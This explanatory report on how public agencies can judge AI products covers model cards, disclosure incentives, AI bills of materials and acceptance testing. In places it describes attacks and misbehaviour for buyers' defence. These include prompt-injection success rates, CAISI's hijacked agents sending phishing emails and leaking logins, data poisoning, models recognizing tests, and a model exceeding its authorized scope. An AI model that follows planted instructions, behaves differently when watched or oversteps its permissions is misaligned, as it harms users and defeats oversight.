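*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 such finished products, all widely used AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. It recorded 45 facts about each from public sources as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were business products of the kind an agency might buy, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers had middling scores in the transparency index.

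The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%). Only four of the 30 products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A buyer of one of the other 26 could probably read a long card about the underlying model, but would find no public safety tests of the product.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any products, and they counted only what companies had made public. An integrator might share more with a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement. However, when the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

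Open-weight models have a longer record of thin documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Card writers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation. Publishing a card had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers a reason to publish one but not necessarily to be frank in it.

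### Why a full card can still mislead

Even a complete card describes the configuration the developer tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, it found that the model's responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. According to the card, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions, of its own claude.ai service. An integrator that builds on the bare model writes its own instructions and may not know that it needs a similar passage. If it leaves one out, the benefits agency, some of whose claimants have attempted suicide, would receive the version with the problem.

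Results can also differ widely between configurations of one model. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a claimant's letter. VentureBeat took the following figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When attackers had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

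An integrator could truthfully advertise the zero, so the agency would have to ask which of these configurations its assistant resembles, how many attempts an attacker could make, and whether the safeguards are on.

OpenAI likewise runs many of its safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, and builds those tests from cases that earlier models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Testing this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the agency can't use those rates to estimate how many files out of 10,000 will go wrong.

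Capability benchmarks have a similar problem because they rarely resemble the buyer's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks. The model's near-perfect performance on puzzles did not carry over to computer tasks, and neither score predicts how well it will handle faint scans.

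The same announcement reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorized scope 0% of the time in a test using very hard or impossible tasks. An earlier model, tested without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A buyer who reads only the announcement will miss this caution.

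Developers also correct cards after publication, so a buyer's saved copy may contain errors. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrongly stated that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of one reasoning benchmark. It later had to correct the card because it had also trained on the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set of questions that it had not used in training. Both companies deserve credit for these corrections, and a developer that issues none is not necessarily more accurate.

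Some models have no card when a buyer needs one. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. When OpenAI updated two smaller models in October, it published a separate card for them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A separate card is useful to an agency on a hosted service if someone tells the agency which version it is using.

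Some models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why silence can persist

Vendors could fill many of these gaps with a single sentence each, and one might expect competition to make them do so. A vendor whose assistant reads faint scans well should want to say so, and buyers should grow suspicious of vendors who say nothing. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds.

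Suppose each vendor's assistant has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A vendor can prove its assistant's quality or stay silent, but it can't fake a result. The agency knows that every vendor knows its own assistant's quality, and it pays in proportion to the quality it expects.

If no vendor discloses its quality, the agency expects each to have the average, 1/2. A vendor with a quality of 0.8 then gains by disclosing, as does every other vendor above 1/2. The remaining vendors have qualities between 0 and 1/2, so the agency expects an average of 1/4, and those above 1/4 disclose too. The same reasoning repeats at 1/8, 1/16 and so on, until only a vendor with a quality of zero has no reason to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this "unravelling" argument in 1981. If its assumptions held, the agency would need no disclosure rules,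 because it could assume that any vendor that didn't disclose had a quality of zero.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when a seller may not have the information, its silence doesn't necessarily signal a bad result. Suppose that only half the vendors have tested their product on faint scans, and that a vendor who hasn't can't prove it. A vendor who reports no result may not have run the test, or may have run it and done badly.

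Let *t* be the quality below which a vendor who has tested prefers silence. Of all vendors, 1/2 are silent because they never tested, and their average quality is 1/2. A further *t*/2 are silent because they tested and found a quality below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. When the agency meets a silent vendor, it therefore expects a quality of

(1/2 · 1/2 + *t*/2 · *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)).

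A vendor whose quality is exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so this expectation must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives 1 + *t*² = 2*t* + 2*t*², or

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every vendor who has tested and found a quality below 0.41 stays silent, and the agency pays silent vendors as if their products had a quality of 0.41. About 71% of all vendors are silent, and about 29% of those are hiding a bad result. The agency is right on average, but it can't tell a vendor who never tested from one who knows its product scores 0.1.

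The calculation also suggests a remedy. If a share *p* of vendors have tested, the equation becomes

*p* · *t*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0.

The threshold falls to about 0.24 when nine in ten vendors have tested, and to about 0.09 when 99 in 100 have. An agency that requires bidders to test therefore leaves them much less room to conceal results, even before it demands to see them. Asking vendors whether they have tested also helps, because a vendor that has must admit it, decline to answer or lie in a signed bid.

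Some developers voluntarily disclose that they ran a test but don't give the result. A late-2025 review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro did this, and that Anthropic's 150-page card did too in several places. In the model, once a seller admits to having tested, ignorance can no longer explain its silence, so the agency should assume the worst about the missing result unless the seller has some other reason to withhold it.

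People are less suspicious of silence than the model requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. First players usually revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many second players guessed too high when the number was withheld, so first players could earn more by hiding a low number. The guesses improved when second players learned the true number after every round.

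A city that replaces its benefits software once a decade gets no such practice. It may also not notice that a vendor has left something out. The second player in the game knows that a number exists, but in the chatbot purchase that Johnson and colleagues described, the city's team never thought of hallucination, so it had no reason to lower its estimate of a vendor who didn't mention it.

AI sales differ from Dye's model in other ways, mostly to the seller's advantage. An AI system's quality has many dimensions, so a vendor can disclose twenty excellent scores and omit the one that matters, and a buyer looking at a long document won't notice the omission. Buyers often can't verify the disclosed scores because they lack the test method or the resources to repeat the test. Dye's model also assumes that chance determines who is informed, but an AI vendor can choose whether to find out. A vendor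 that suspects a bad result can skip the test, save the money, and later say truthfully that it knows of no problem.

### Secrets, misuse and cost

Developers have reasons for withholding information other than hiding bad results. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware or training data in its 2023 technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Cost is another reason, especially for small companies.

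The competitive reason is plausible for training methods and data, since a rival could copy what it learned. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, among other things, which fits this explanation. Requests for component records meet the same resistance. But IBM scored 95 while competing for business customers, and disclosed six facts that no other company did. IBM does not sell one of the most capable models, so its methods may be worth less to a rival than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. However, a buyer rarely needs to know how to reproduce the model. An error rate on faint scans reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained it, although it may reveal that a competitor's product is better.

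Preventing misuse is the strongest reason for withholding facts, though it covers only some of them. Publishing the prompts that got the most help with a biological weapon, or a working method of getting past the filters, would give them to anyone who wanted such a weapon. The developer can publish its conclusion without the method, as Anthropic did when it stated which class of weapon Opus 5.5 might help to make. It can show more to a government tester or to a customer with a particular need. Preventing misuse doesn't justify withholding ordinary failures. Nobody becomes more dangerous by learning that an assistant invents figures when a scan is faint, and a caseworker who knows this can check the figures.

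Cost can't explain much of what the large developers leave out, since they already publish 200-page cards. It is also a weak excuse for the large integrators in the agent index, which include Microsoft and ServiceNow. Testing is a real burden for a company of three people, because every customer has different forms and a proper test on them takes time. The agency could reduce that burden by supplying a few hundred scans with the correct figures attached and the claimants' personal details removed. Even a vendor that can't run the test can write "we have not tested this", so that the agency at least knows where to begin its own testing.

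## What supply-chain records show about an AI system

A model card covers one company's model, but the benefits agency bought a product with many other parts, and it may not know what they are. Buyers of ordinary software can use a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that they can search when someone discovers a flaw in one of them. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The agency can learn from this list whose model it is renting, but much less about what that model can do.

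### The document assistant, part by part

Companies mostly write these lists in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. If the agency asks for a list and the integrator agrees, it might look like this invented example, shown here without the computer notation.

| Part | What the integrator writes | Who knew it first | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model M, version 4.1, released June 3, 2026. Made by the developer, supplied by the cloud company | Developer | Unknown (hosted) |
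| Fine-tuning data | 12,000 benefits letters with approved summaries. Contains personal data | Integrator | Recorded |
| Adapter | Forms adapter 2.3, derived from Model M 4.1 | Integrator | Unknown (stored by the cloud company) |
| System instructions | Version 17 | Integrator | Recorded |
| Connected tools | Case-file search, read-only; image resizer 1.8 | Integrator and the resizer's authors | Recorded |
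| Hosting | The cloud company's data center, named region | Cloud company | Not applicable |
| Licences | Commercial terms for Model M; open-source licence for the resizer | Each supplier | Not applicable |

The first row names both the company that made the model and the company that supplies it. In the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) recommend separate fields for the two because a model may pass through distributors and hosts. The agency's invoices show only the integrator, and the integrator's invoices show only the cloud company.

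An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a base model behaves. Its entry in the supply-chain records should identify the exact base model it modifies, since the developer's test results for that model may not hold once the adapter is added.

SPDX has two entries for licences, both of which the Linux Foundation (2024) lists as mandatory in its guide to the format. One is the licence the supplier declares, and the other is the licence the record's author concludes actually applies.

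The image resizer may be the most useful entry for this agency, but only an official who already worries about faint scans is likely to notice it and ask how small the images become.

### What the formats and guidelines require

An integrator can produce a valid SPDX record without stating how well the assistant reads forms. SPDX has nine parts, called profiles, and only the core one is compulsory. An integrator that chooses to follow the AI profile must give the model's supplier, version, release date, purpose, download location and licences. The download location is an awkward requirement for a hosted model, which the integrator can't download. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists performance figures, degree of autonomy and an assessment of safety risk as optional.

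CycloneDX covers more kinds of component. Version 1.7, which became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), describes hardware and services as well as software and models. It recommends, but does not require, a model-card section for each model. This section typically holds training parameters, datasets and performance figures, according to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*. If the integrator fills it in by copying the developer's published card, anything missing from that card will also be missing from the agency's copy.

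In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what an AI bill of materials should contain. They list 50 "minimum elements", none of them mandatory. One element, the model description, covers the model's capabilities, known limitations and ancestry. The performance elements cover security and measures such as uptime and response time, so an assistant that quickly gives made-up figures could still do well on them. The group also considered an element for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements.

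No element explicitly covers the system's standing instructions, which is surprising given how much those instructions affected Claude Mythos 5's responses about suicide. An integrator could still list them under CycloneDX, which allows configurations as components.

Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't set a minimum standard, and that some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They offer 21 fields for officials to consider instead, all about datasets and models, to be used alongside an ordinary software list. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from other countries published newer guidance on software lists in July, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a US text from 2021, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance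 on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains.

### Hashes, signatures and the missing file

A record is of little use if someone can change a component without anyone noticing. Hashes and signatures make such changes detectable, and they work best when the model is a downloadable file.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the same program on the same file gets the same string. If even one of a model's billions of parameters changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the original string.

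Suppose the integrator had used an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model file and its hash. The integrator downloads the file, computes the hash itself and compares the two. If they match, nobody has swapped or damaged the file on the way. The integrator copies the hash into its record, adds entries for its own parts, and signs the record with its secret key. The agency checks the signature with the matching public key, which confirms that the integrator issued the record and that nobody has edited it since. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, it can compute the hash again next year to check that the file hasn't changed.

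These checks don't show that any entry is true. If the integrator names the wrong base model and signs the record, the signature will still verify. But the agency can then prove who made the false statement, which would help in a dispute.

The model the agency actually has is hosted, so the chain breaks at the first row of the table. The integrator sends scans to the cloud company and receives summaries, but never handles the model file. Under the G7 guidelines, the author of the record should then mark the hash as unknown, which leaves only the label "version 4.1" to identify the model. If the developer altered the model but kept the label, the record would stay the same, and nobody at the agency could detect the change from it.

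The cloud company has the file, so it could compute the hash and sign a statement that this is the model it runs for the integrator. The agency would be trusting the cloud company instead of checking for itself, but a signed statement is better than a label. Without one, the agency's best chance of noticing a change is to rerun its own tests.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, released a model called Composer 2. Users reportedly found the name Kimi K2.5 in a model identifier and posted it on X. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had developed Kimi K2.5 and published its weights. In a thread on Cursor's forum titled *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a customer soon asked whether Composer 2 was a modified version of Kimi K2.5, and why Cursor had not mentioned this in its release post or documentation.

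Cursor confirmed within days that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). eWeek credits users with the discovery, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. In both accounts outsiders found the base model, which customers could not have learned about from even a careful reading of Cursor's announcement.

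Building on an open-weight model is sensible, and a customer could test Composer 2 on its own code without knowing where the model came from. Running weights from a Chinese company does not by itself send anyone's code to China. But there were several things a customer could not assess.

The first question was whether the customer was allowed to use the product. Congress had just restricted the use of "covered AI" in work on US defense and intelligence contracts. According to *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the definition covers AI developed by any company based in China and anything from the developer DeepSeek and its parent. Whether it also covers a Chinese model that an American company has trained further is a question for lawyers, but a defense contractor using Composer 2 had no reason to ask them.

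The licence was another. According to the forum customer who quoted it, Moonshot's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or more than 100 million monthly users, to display the Kimi K2 name prominently. Cursor got its licence through Fireworks, which hosted the model, and the terms may have been different. But a customer that relies on a tool every day has some interest in whether the supplier is entitled to sell it.

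Customers also couldn't use what other people knew about Kimi K2.5. If a researcher had published a weakness in it, a Composer 2 user would have assumed that the report concerned somebody else's product. A user who knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 would have known to check whether the weakness had survived Cursor's training.

Robinson's figure of a quarter measures how much computing each company used, which doesn't establish how much Composer 2 inherited. A model can gain most of its capabilities in the first quarter of its training, or lose many of them in the rest. Robinson also said the two models' benchmark results differed, so Kimi's published scores would have been a poor guide to Composer 2's.

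A single entry for the model's ancestry would have given customers the name of the base model, though in a voluntary scheme Cursor could have left it blank. The origin apparently came out because of a careless label, and a more careful vendor might still be keeping it secret. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, came out in May on the same base. This time, Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base on the day of release.

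### What even an accurate record leaves out

If the agency's record is complete and every entry is true, the agency can answer some questions quickly. If someone finds a security hole in image resizer 1.8, the agency can search the record in seconds and know that day whether it has a problem. If a supplier is sold to a foreign owner, the agency can find every product that depends on that supplier. If the developer withdraws version 4.1, the agency knows that the forms adapter also needs attention.

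The organization still won't know whether the assistant invents figures, because that depends on the model's training and on how the parts work together. Friedman and Leiserson, who want these records to be compulsory, concede that a record of what a system is made from can't fully capture how it behaves at a given moment.

In data poisoning, an attacker puts documents where a developer is likely to collect training data, such as the public web. The documents train the model to do something unusual when its input contains a particular phrase. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change.

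In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a behaviour in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the attack did not require a fixed share of the training data, and the larger models were no safer from it. The behaviour was mild, producing gibberish on cue, and the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiment did not show that 250 documents would also be enough for those models, or for more harmful behaviour.

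The entry for a poisoned dataset would give the correct name, source, date and licence. The hash would also match, which would show only that the dataset, including its poisoned documents, was unchanged. Reading the data wouldn't help much either. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a reviewer who read a million at random would have about a 22% chance of coming across even one.

The record becomes useful again after someone discovers the attack. If investigators trace the poisoned data to a particular collection of web pages, only buyers whose records include a dataset entry can look up whether their model was trained on it.

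Unfortunately, those entries are the most likely to be missing. Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so Friedman and Leiserson expect the fields for its origin, ancestry and country to be empty most often for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have vendors write down what they don't know, which would at least show whether a vendor lacks the information or just left it out.

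Evidence on how complete these records are in practice is mostly indirect, but the 2025 transparency index found secrecy about training data, which suggests that many records will have gaps. Automation won't close these gaps. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial tool that fills in a record from whatever the model's source provides and lets staff edit some of the fields by hand. If the source has no information on the training data, the tool will presumably export a record without it.

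### The Army's plan and the industry's objections

The US Army wanted to make its AI suppliers provide these records because it was worried about security. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) answers the Army's request for information, which described a detailed list of the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model. Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, had warned of hidden malicious code and of models trained on deliberately distorted data, and in August 2023 he called the plan "critical".

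On April 22, 2024, Bang told reporters that the Army had dropped it. Suppliers would instead provide a "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with a few statistics about the algorithm. According to Breaking Defense, he said the card was "not as detailed or necessarily as threatening to industry about IP".

Companies had feared that the Army could use the records to reverse-engineer their algorithms, or that a competitor might get hold of them. *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*, an article from the law firm Wiley, calls this concern reasonable, given what companies spend developing algorithms. The Army insisted that it wanted to manage cyber risks and had no interest in anyone's intellectual property.

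The objection has some force against a list that covers training data and settings, since a rival could learn from those, but much less against naming the base model. When Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, they were no closer to being able to build Composer 2 themselves. They did learn that the product was less homegrown than it had seemed. A company may well prefer to hide that, but buyers shouldn't treat it as a trade secret.

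The Army did better with ordinary software. In August 2024, after nearly two years of consulting industry, it ordered its buyers to start requiring software bills of materials in most new contracts that involve software. Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024) reports that the main contractor must pass this requirement on to subcontractors, which makes it a "flowdown" requirement. These bills of materials mostly list components made by others, which probably explains why companies found them easier to accept.

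Proposals to extend software bills of materials to AI keep recurring. Congress's explanatory statement on the 2026 defense act says that policies on these records should also apply to the department's AI systems "where feasible". Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, quotes this in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* and proposes a standard record to put it into practice. The record would include the model card and the results of deliberate attacks on the system. That would make it considerably more useful for judging behaviour, but only because test results would be added to the list of parts.

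As an easier first step, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a contractor keep its own inventory and answer specific questions from it, such as whether any component comes from a named company. The contractor could keep its training data secret. The buyer would have to trust the answers, though a contractor that lied to the government could face a claim for fraud.

In June 2026 a member of Congress proposed going much further. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would forbid the defense department to sign or renew a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submits a full record. The contractor must then be able to update the record within 48 hours of a request. The record includes training data, so the old objection would apply in full. But it also covers the AI agents in a system and whether each can read, write or execute. The benefits agency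 could ask for only that entry, and filling it in would probably not reveal any of the vendor's secrets.

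## How buyers test a system before accepting it and after each change

An acceptance test is a trial that a buyer runs before committing to a system, and the purchase depends on the result. The benefits agency can use one to measure how often the document assistant gets an income wrong on the agency's own forms. The agency may not know this error rate even if it has a system card, a list of parts and a signed bid.

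### An acceptance test for the document assistant

The agency writes down what counts as failure before anyone sees a test result. Otherwise, officials who liked the demonstration may excuse errors, for example by blaming a wrong figure on the scanner. For this system the list might have four entries: a figure in the summary that is not in the file, a claim to have read pages that the assistant skipped, one claimant's details in another's summary, and any change to a record. Each entry needs its own limit. The agency might tolerate wrong figures in up to 1% of files, if a simple program that copies fields from the forms achieves that rate, but reject the system over a single altered record.

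Then the agency needs test files. Suppose it draws 300 at random from the past year and adds 300 more with faint scans. Two caseworkers separately write down the correct figures for each file, and a third settles their disagreements. At twenty minutes a file, the first two will spend a total of 400 hours. This is probably the most expensive part of the test, but the agency can reuse the answers each time the system changes.

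The vendor should not see these files beforehand, because it could tune the product to them, perhaps without meaning to. Scans that the agency gave the vendor to practise on are therefore no use for acceptance testing. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22, requires US agencies to use data they define themselves when they independently evaluate a system. The vendor should have no access to this data, which should resemble the data the system will process in use.

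Keeping test files secret from the vendor is hard with a hosted service, because the files have to pass through the vendor's computers. The agency can keep the correct answers to itself, forbid the vendor to retain or study the files, and mix the test files with everyday ones.

Testers should use the same system that caseworkers will use, including the scanner, the image resizer, the standing instructions and the agency's own network. The list of parts can serve as a checklist. Testers should log in with a caseworker's permissions, but work on a copy of the case database so that a mistake harms nobody. A vendor may offer a separate test version instead, but that version could run on a better model or receive larger images, and testing it would have missed the shrunken scans.

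The agency also has to look for capabilities it did not ask for. It could give two caseworkers and a security specialist a few days and a list of everything the assistant can read, change or contact. They might ask the assistant to name a claimant's relatives from photographs, or to open the file of someone outside their caseload. They might also plant an instruction in a claimant's letter and see whether the assistant follows it. When an attempt works, the agency can remove the access that made it possible, forbid that use or allow it.

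A program can score the figures by comparing them with the caseworkers' answers. People have to judge whether a summary leaves out something important, and they will judge more fairly if they don't know which vendor's product wrote it. If the agency uses another language model as a grader to save time, it should first compare that model's grades with people's on about a hundred summaries. It should also avoid combining everything into one score, because a product that gets 99.5% of figures right could still score 99% overall after once showing a caseworker the wrong claimant's medical history.

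If the assistant passes, one office uses it for a month while its caseworkers continue to read every file. This limited trial tests the people as well as the software. A supervisor could put an error into each of 20 summaries, hold back the decisions on those files, and count how many errors the caseworkers notice. Suppose they notice 16. If the assistant summarizes 10,000 files a week and gets 1% wrong, staff who check as carefully as these did would miss about 20 of the 100 bad summaries. Caseworkers may check less carefully by the sixth month, so the agency should repeat the test.

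### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the assistant summarizes the 300 randomly chosen files without a single wrong figure. It is tempting to conclude that it doesn't make them.

Let *p* be the true share of files on which it fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The agency can ask how large *p* could be before so good a result would happen only 5% of the time:

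(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", in which the bound after *n* trials with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The agency processes about 50,000 files in a five-week month. A failure rate of 1% would mean about 500 wrong summaries, and the perfect test result can't rule that out. The true rate may well be much lower, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, too many for caseworkers to check by hand. For outcomes that rare, such as an altered record, removing the assistant's permission to change records makes more sense than testing whether it would misuse that permission.

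The calculation also works when there are a few failures. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of files in the sample. If one file in ten has a faint scan, the 300 random files include about 30 of them. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of about 10% for faint scans, which is too loose to be much use, so the agency added 300 more faint scans. It should report their result separately, because they make up half of the test files but only a tenth of the real ones.

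The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials are independent. Three hundred pages from 30 claimants, all typed by the same clinic, may be closer to 30 independent trials than to 300. Running the same 30 files ten times each has a similar problem, though it shows whether the assistant gives different answers to the same file.

Retesting can also make the results unreliable. A system that fails on 1% of files has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-file test with no failures. If the vendor can submit ten slightly altered versions with the same failure rate, each tested on fresh files, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The agency should limit the number of attempts and record the failed ones. If it shows the vendor which files the system failed on, it needs new files for the next round.

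### Rare conditions and false alarms

The integrator now offers an extra feature that flags files containing a forged medical letter. In a fair test, it caught 95% of forgeries and passed 97% of files without one. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 files the agency receives each week contain a forgery.

| | Forged letter | No forged letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 299 | 318 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,681 | 9,682 |
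| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The feature classifies 9,700 of 10,000 files correctly, so the vendor can advertise 97% accuracy. But 299 of its 318 flags, or 94%, are of honest claimants, and a feature that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

The vendor may even have evidence that the feature's flags are reliable. If it tested the feature on 500 forged files and 500 honest ones, and the feature flagged 475 of the forged files and 15 of the honest ones, then 97% of the flags were correct. In the office, 6% of the same feature's flags are correct, because forgeries are much rarer among claimants than in the vendor's test. Hospitals had the same problem with a tool for predicting sepsis made by the software company Epic.

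The feature's value depends on what the agency does after a flag. If a clerk spends five minutes telephoning the doctor about each flag, the 318 calls take about 26 hours a week and find 19 forgeries. If a flag suspends the payment, almost 300 disabled people a week wrongly lose their income. The agency should therefore ask a vendor how many flags to expect per 10,000 of the agency's files and how many of those flags will be correct.

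### Why failing to find an ability proves little

If a tester gets the assistant to identify a claimant's brother from a photograph and confirms the answer, that shows the assistant can do this. Twenty failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

Sometimes testers miss a weakness only because they make too few attempts. Suppose a trick for extracting another claimant's file works once in 100 attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work. Someone who tries it 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a script can make that many attempts in about an hour.

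A test can also mislead buyers if its setting differs from the one in which they will use the system. An assistant without email access can't send a claimant's details to a stranger, but it may do so after an update connects it to the agency's mail server. Similarly, a test in English doesn't show how the assistant will handle instructions in Polish.

The model may also have recognized the test, as some models show signs of doing. At a public hearing held by the US General Services Administration (GSA) in July 2026, someone warned that models may give the answers evaluators expect, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The problem is probably worse for a staged test of sabotage than for a test on real disability claims, which look the same to the assistant whether or not it is being tested. The agency can reduce the problem further by leaving the word "test" out of file and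 account names. It can also compare its test results with the error rate that caseworkers find during the trial. A large gap would mean that something differed between the test and the trial, but it could just as easily be the files as the model's behavior.

Positive results can mislead too. A model may have guessed the answer to a public test or memorized it, and a single success doesn't show that it can do the task reliably. But if the agency doesn't want the model to have a capability, even occasional success is usually a problem.

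A finding that a system cannot do something deserves more weight when the testers had plenty of time and tools, tried methods that had worked on similar systems, and stopped because extra effort no longer helped. The most reliable findings of this kind depend mostly on limits outside the model. If the image resizer has reduced a figure to four grey dots, no prompt will recover it from that image. Similarly, an administrator can check directly that the assistant's account has no permission to open other claimants' files, and that limit remains if the model becomes more capable.

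### Who can test for a buyer

Many buyers have no security specialist and can't spare 400 hours of caseworkers' time. A small office should still test the system on 30 of its own files, which would probably prevent many bad purchases. If the system fails on one file in ten, the test has a 96% chance of turning up at least one failure.

Agencies with similar forms can also share the testing. If ten offices each run 300 trials of the same configuration without an error, their 3,000 combined trials lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.1%, provided that their files are alike. Vought forbids contract terms that would stop a US agency from disclosing internally how a vendor tests or what the tests found. He also directed GSA to set up an online repository where agencies can share tools and knowledge about buying AI.

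M-25-22 lets the vendor do the testing when that is most appropriate. The agency must then watch the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. This concession makes sense for a small agency, but watching a test closely takes some of the same expertise as running one.

National institutes can examine dangers that no benefits office could. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks covering subjects including software engineering, science, mathematics, cybersecurity and resistance to misuse.

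The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform similarly on 13 of the benchmarks.

The security results were more interesting for a buyer. CAISI built agents on DeepSeek and American models, gave them ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, and placed malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In another test, which used a common method of getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with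 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The benefits agency could have used the first of these security results, because a claimant's letter can contain a hidden instruction. A buyer could not easily have produced that result, which takes skill in writing attacks that work and many models to compare. But "12 times as likely" compares models in CAISI's scenarios and can't be used alone to estimate how many letters in 10,000 would succeed against this assistant. An integrator's filters or permissions could make the result better or worse.

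CAISI is also a government body comparing its own country's products with a rival's, and the Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof of American dominance. That is a reason to examine the methods, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other laboratories can run the models and check the results. All seven models are now more than a year old, so buyers shouldn't use these scores to choose a system in 2026. They can still measure how often a planted instruction succeeds against a system they are considering and compare that rate with the rates for other systems.

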